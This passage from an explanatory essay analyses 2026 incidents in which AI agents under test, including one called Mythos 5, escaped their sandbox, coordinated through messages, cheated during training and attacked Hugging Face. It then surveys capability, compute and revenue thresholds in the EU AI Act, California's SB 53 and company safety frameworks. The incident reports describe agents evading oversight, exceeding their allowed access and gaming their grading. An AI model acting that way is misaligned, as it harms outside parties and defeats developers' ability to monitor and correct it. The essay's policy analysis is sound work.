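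AISI similarly reports that it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked and had not told them to avoid deceiving people. OpenAI says the instructions for the same tests named several systems as out of scope but never explained how the agents could use the internet. If the internet connection had been closed, Mythos 5 could not have contacted anyone outside.

Training is a further cause that neither "capability" nor "setting" describes well. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. Financiarul reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors criticised the grading because an agent that admitted failure got the same failing grade as one caught cheating, so it had nothing to lose by trying to cheat. Two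 equally capable models in the same test could behave very differently if their developers had rewarded different things.

According to California's complaint, another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, even though OpenAI had strengthened its protections. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, whereas in July its agents had been active inside Hugging Face for days before the company noticed. But the run continued for another two hours because nothing stopped it automatically. A security specialist could reasonably call this another preventable fault, and a safety researcher could point out that an agent had escaped again.

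### Why both causes can be necessary

In AISI's July evaluation, five models had the same internet access as Mythos 5 but took no unsanctioned action. Access alone was therefore not enough to cause such action in those runs, though with only 44 runs, the true rate of unsanctioned action could be as high as about 7%. Mythos 5 could not have reached real people without the access. The incident would probably not have happened if AISI had used only the other five models or had closed the connection.

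It can be impossible to say how much each cause contributed to a harm. In an invented example, a weak agent in a well-protected setting causes one incident per million runs. A stronger agent in the same setting causes 10, and so does the weak agent in a poorly protected setting. The stronger agent in the poorly protected setting causes 100. Of the 99 extra incidents, the stronger agent alone would have caused 9 and the poorer protection alone another 9. The other 81 happen only when both change, and there is no single correct way to divide them between the two causes.

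For the same reason, we can't conclude from the hundredfold effect in OpenAI's test and the 4.6-fold difference between Astra and Sol that the setting matters about 20 times more. The second figure comes from a different test, run by AISI, and the size of each effect depends on the baseline. For example, GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in AISI's simulations, so the ratio between Astra and GPT-5.5 has no finite value.

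A setting can also become unsafe without anyone changing it. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The building firm could make the same mistake with its payment agent. A loophole in the approval rules might do no harm for years because the agent never found it, until a routine upgrade brought in an agent that did. The owner could fairly blame either the upgrade or the loophole.

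Which cause looks more important depends on which cases are compared. OpenAI's customers use models similar in scale to the one behind the attack without breaking into Hugging Face, so the most noticeable difference between their use and the July test is the test's missing safeguards. Among the seven models in AISI's evaluation, the difference that stands out most is between Mythos 5 and the other six.

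Even the model and the setting together don't determine what an agent does in a particular run. Some agents in the July attack read the message board and declined to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, with what safeguards, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. These questions are more useful than asking for a single cause, because each could lead to a different change.

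### How Kapoor and Narayanan revised their view

The incidents fit poorly with the earlier argument in "AI as Normal Technology" that risks arise mainly when people deploy a system. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was never a product and was still in the first of the essay's four stages.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underplayed how unevenly AI improves, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could advance in fields such as cybersecurity.

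Their admission about development weakens their original case most. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms gives society time to adapt to AI products, but it can't protect anyone from an agent that escapes during a test. Their mistake about precautions is easier to reconcile with that case because it concerns how companies behave, not what AI can do.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with security specialists that the incidents are mainly a security problem, and they think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They prefer to identify particular dangers and defend against each, rather than assume that an agent acting outside its instructions is inherently catastrophic. But they now consider cyberattacks an urgent danger of this kind, because agents can carry them out without human help. They find it plausible that better agents will give attackers an advantage over defenders.

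They also think the incidents support their continuity hypothesis, that AI's effects will grow gradually enough for society to notice and respond. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small.

But obvious traces help only if somebody looks at them. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another on 12 May, and the company did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument also depends on people being able to detect what agents are doing by the time agents can cause serious harm. Cotra's fear that there may be no further warning is a fear that agents could become able to cause serious harm first, and we can't tell from the incidents of 2026 whether they will.

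## How laws and company policies use capability

A rule that requires extra precautions needs a trigger, a fact that determines which companies or systems the rule covers. Each of the three positions implies a different trigger. People who think capability decides the risk want precautions to start when a model can do something dangerous, even if its developer never releases it. Those who stress adoption would rather regulate what hospitals, banks and other users do with AI, and strengthen the defences around them. People worried about weak systems would base the rule on the kind of decision an institution hands over, however simple the software. Lawmakers have used all of these triggers, along with two that are easier to check: the computing power a developer used and the money it earns.

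### Compute and reach in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities. People can use general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, for many different tasks.

The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose AI models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111*, an explanatory note, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. An unchanged model could therefore stop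 meeting this definition if its rivals improved.

To make the category workable, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider can contest this presumption, but it must show, based on what the model can do, that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

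Providers in this category have to evaluate their models, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

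*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed the Commission to raise the compute figure, partly to spare their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the figure within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The July 2026 text still has the original figure.

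A fixed threshold can cover too many models and also miss capable ones. As developers train larger models, some that are nowhere near the frontier will pass 10²⁵ operations. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take fewer than 4 × 10²³ three years later, and the presumption would not cover a model trained with that amount.

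The Commission can address some of these gaps by designating models individually. In doing so, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. As adopted in 2024, the annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach and affordances therefore count even in the part of the Act that concerns capability. However, these criteria matter only if the Commission decides to assess a model, while the compute presumption applies automatically.

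### Rules that depend on the use

The Act's other main category, high-risk systems, depends mostly on purpose. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit checks, insurance pricing, education, law enforcement and migration among the areas in this category. If the building firm uses its language model to pay invoices, the model probably isn't high-risk. If the firm uses the same model to choose which job applicants to interview, the model probably is high-risk, and a much cruder scoring program used for the same job probably is too. The Act also bans some practices regardless of how capable the technology is. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces as examples.

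The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The Dutch childcare model, which adjusted its own scoring, would probably have been covered. Robodebt might not have been, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote, such as dividing a yearly income by 26. A law that classifies systems by their purpose can therefore still miss the least capable ones if it covers only AI.

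These rules will also take effect late. After amendments in 2026, the duties for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when its rules take effect is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, although a separate provision applies to public authorities. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, so the EU has regulated these models sooner than the kinds of decisions that have already hurt people.

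### Revenue and the size of a catastrophe

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses both compute and revenue. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and places its heaviest duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also uses revenue.

Revenue is easy to check and shows which companies can afford to comply. It is also a rough guide to reach, since companies with large sales usually have many customers. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded start-up with no sales could train a very capable model and avoid the heaviest duties.

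SB 53 also defines the catastrophic risk it aims to prevent as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. In California, the harm has to come from a single incident involving particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Harm on the scale of Robodebt wouldn't qualify if it came from thousands of separate decisions.

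Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage such risks, including risks from models they use only internally, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. A developer can also make violations less likely by promising less in its framework.

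### Thresholds that companies set themselves

In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Most of the companies that have done so define their thresholds by what a model can do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, because a model with that much skill could do damage or be stolen before its release.

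Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers models that could significantly help groups with more expertise to cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1 and released it with filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft.

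Deciding whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds requires a lot of judgement. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2026 policy doesn't specify in advance which tests would settle this. The standard is a compelling argument that the model hasn't significantly raised the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. Anthropic has conceded that, on a literal reading of CB-2, many models already give "significant help". It says this reading doesn't match the risk it had in mind and that it will probably revise the wording.

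Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", so it depends on consequences as well as capability. The company's framework also takes the scale of deployment into account. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Khlaaf and Myers West, quotes the company's plan to consider "the critical capability and deployment context" when setting the strength of safeguards.

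Differences like these can lead companies to treat similar models differently. In April 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, added safeguards and started a programme of trusted access. Claude Mythos Preview did better on AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones, finishing it in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 2. But Anthropic's policy required nothing in response, because it had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of the policy had put off setting one, and the next version dropped the category. Anthropic could still take precautions, but an outsider couldn't have predicted them from the policy.

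Vague policies are common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers assessed written commitments, so a company with a low score might still behave well. Several policies have changed since.

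### The case for and against capability triggers

The best argument for capability triggers is that they can apply before a model causes harm. A developer knows before training starts how much computing a model will need, and can test what the model can do before releasing it. Information about how people use the model is the most relevant to harm, but it comes only after release, when some of the harm may already have happened. Frontier developers are also easier to inspect than users because there are far fewer of them, and a test for a dangerous skill doesn't require anyone to foresee every use.

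Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and capability as the main trigger for safeguards. This seems a sensible answer to the complaint that compute is a poor proxy. Regulators would still have to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improved, because missing a dangerous model is worse than testing some models unnecessarily.

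One weakness of capability scores is that they vary with how much computing power testers use to run the model. On the test The Last Ones, letting a model process 100 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails a test with little computing power might pass with more, so a threshold has to specify the amount.

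Capability scores also leave out users and defences. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. No model released before 2026 had completed The Last Ones, so that agent would not have reached a threshold based on completing the test. Capability thresholds also leave out what a model tends to do, which mattered at least as much as what it could do in the July attack.

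### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Regulators in other industries often start from the harm and set a limit on how likely it may be. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year. From such limits, engineers can work out how reliable each part has to be.

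Koessler and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, for example how much a model may raise the chance of a given amount of economic damage. Researchers then analyze how a model's abilities could lead to that damage and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, which becomes the capability threshold. They use the same analysis to find which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit.

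They don't think companies should base decisions on the risk estimates alone, because the estimates are still highly unreliable and a company would have an incentive to produce low ones. Jackson and colleagues add in their workshop paper that the methods used for reactors and aircraft assume engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose model.

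### The cyber calculation step by step

Anterola and colleagues tried the method in July 2026. Like ours, their formula multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success, but it also multiplies by the cost of each success, so the result is in dollars. It has no separate term for attacks that defenders stop.

They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion of damage a year, and divide this among ten kinds of crime. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away access to their accounts, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each:

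80,000,000 × 10% × $10,000 = $80 billion

Next they suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Criminals then make 20% more phishing attempts, and 12% of the extra ones succeed:

16,000,000 × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

For ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, they assume 5,000 extra attempts at a cost of $4 million per success. Here they take the success rate from Mythos Preview's 6 completions in 10 attempts:

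5,000 × 60% × $4,000,000 = $12 billion

The extra harm from the ten kinds of crime totals $67.9 billion a year. The researchers then adjust this total for who can use the model.

| Who can use the model | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with a copy they can download and alter | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| Any customer, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
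| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper then compares this result, $67.9 billion, with SB 53's figure of $1 billion. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what they would have with open access.

Very little of this comes from measurement.

| Input | Where it comes from |
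|---|---|
| $500 billion of damage a year | An estimate from surveys of victims and spending on security, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| 60% success against large companies | A measurement, from 10 attempts in a simulation without active defenders |
| Division among ten kinds of crime | Guesses chosen to add up to $500 billion |
| Number of extra attempts | Guesses, from 2% to 20% |
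| Success rates for other crimes | Guesses |
| Effect of filters and vetting | Guesses |
| Benefit of AI to defenders | Set at zero |

The researchers say that these guesses illustrate a method and shouldn't be used to decide on a release, and that SB 53's $1 billion refers to one incident, whereas their total adds up a year of mostly small crimes. They are confident only that open access would exceed $1 billion, which remains true at either end of their range for total damage. But they checked this without varying their guess for the number of extra attempts. Their conclusion about vetted customers is even less certain, because if vetting let through four times as much misuse as they guessed, the harm would be about $1.3 billion.

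More seriously, the result hardly depends on the capability test. For a model that never completed the simulated attack, the same calculation still gives $49.9 billion, because most of the total comes from phishing and other simple crimes. By that standard, much weaker models would also be far over the limit. Restricting the strongest model might prevent only the remaining $18 billion, since criminals could keep using the weaker ones.

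The paper proposes requiring safeguards for any model that completes The Last Ones at all on a budget of 100 million tokens, a threshold that doesn't come from the dollar figures. To avoid relying on one lucky run, the researchers would require the lower end of a statistical interval to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success meets that requirement, so the rule needs a stricter test.

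For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to produce any number. For AI systems that automate AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and measured the speed of progress instead. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's is twice the historical rate for a year. If "several months" means three and the two baseline rates are the same, both amount to one extra year of progress:

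(5 − 1) × ¼ year = (2 − 1) × 1 year

This is probably the paper's most useful result, because it shows that two policies with very different wording can require much the same thing.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, object to who sets the thresholds as well as to the methods. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the size of a risk, while society decides how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organisations have taken over both jobs in AI, and have used the idea of an arms race with China to justify weaker standards.

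They also argue that tests of general capability can't show that a system is safe. Aviation regulators approve each design against particular requirements and have no single test for every kind of vehicle. Similarly, a high score on puzzles doesn't show that a model is fit to help an army choose targets. Safety engineers would want to know what the system is for, how it might fail in that use, and how often people could tolerate such failures.

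This argument is convincing for a hospital or an army that is deciding whether to rely on a model. It is less helpful against criminals, who don't seek approval for how they use a model, or against an agent that breaks out of a test, which isn't serving any approved purpose. A general capability test can show that a dangerous skill exists, though not that a model is safe for a particular job.

Their complaint about legitimacy is harder to answer. Elected lawmakers chose the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in SB 53, but those thresholds only define how severe a catastrophe must be. Nobody has voted on what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. When Anterola and colleagues compare yearly expected harm with $1 billion, they treat a definition of catastrophe as a limit on acceptable losses. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the best claim to set such limits, although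 they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime.

### Making society more resilient

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm, whatever its source. Companies can keep backups and fix software flaws faster, laboratories can screen orders for dangerous genetic material, and governments can protect people who report incidents. For benefits decisions, resilience might mean an appeals body that publishes its rulings and a staffed telephone line.

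These measures work even if nobody identifies the dangerous model in advance. They work against older models, foreign models and criminals who use no AI, and they still work after someone has published a model that nobody can withdraw. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because many organisations would depend on the same few systems and be exposed to the same flaws.

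But resilience takes time and money, and the people who pay for it often didn't build the model. It may also protect less well against skilled attackers than against ordinary crime. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defences cancelled out all the extra phishing, simple malware and similar crime, about $18 billion of extra harm a year would remain, mostly from attacks on large companies. That figure is as uncertain as the others, but most organisations find it easier to block a fraudulent email than a determined intruder.

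Resilience is weakest where a harm can't be undone. A company can restore its files from a backup, and a government can return money it wrongly took. Better hospitals and faster vaccines would reduce the deaths in an engineered pandemic but couldn't reverse them, and there would be no recovery from a disaster that killed everyone. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, which won't work if the first accident is irreversible. For those harms, governments need a way to act before anyone is hurt. Capability tests have faults, but they are among the few sources of warning available that early.
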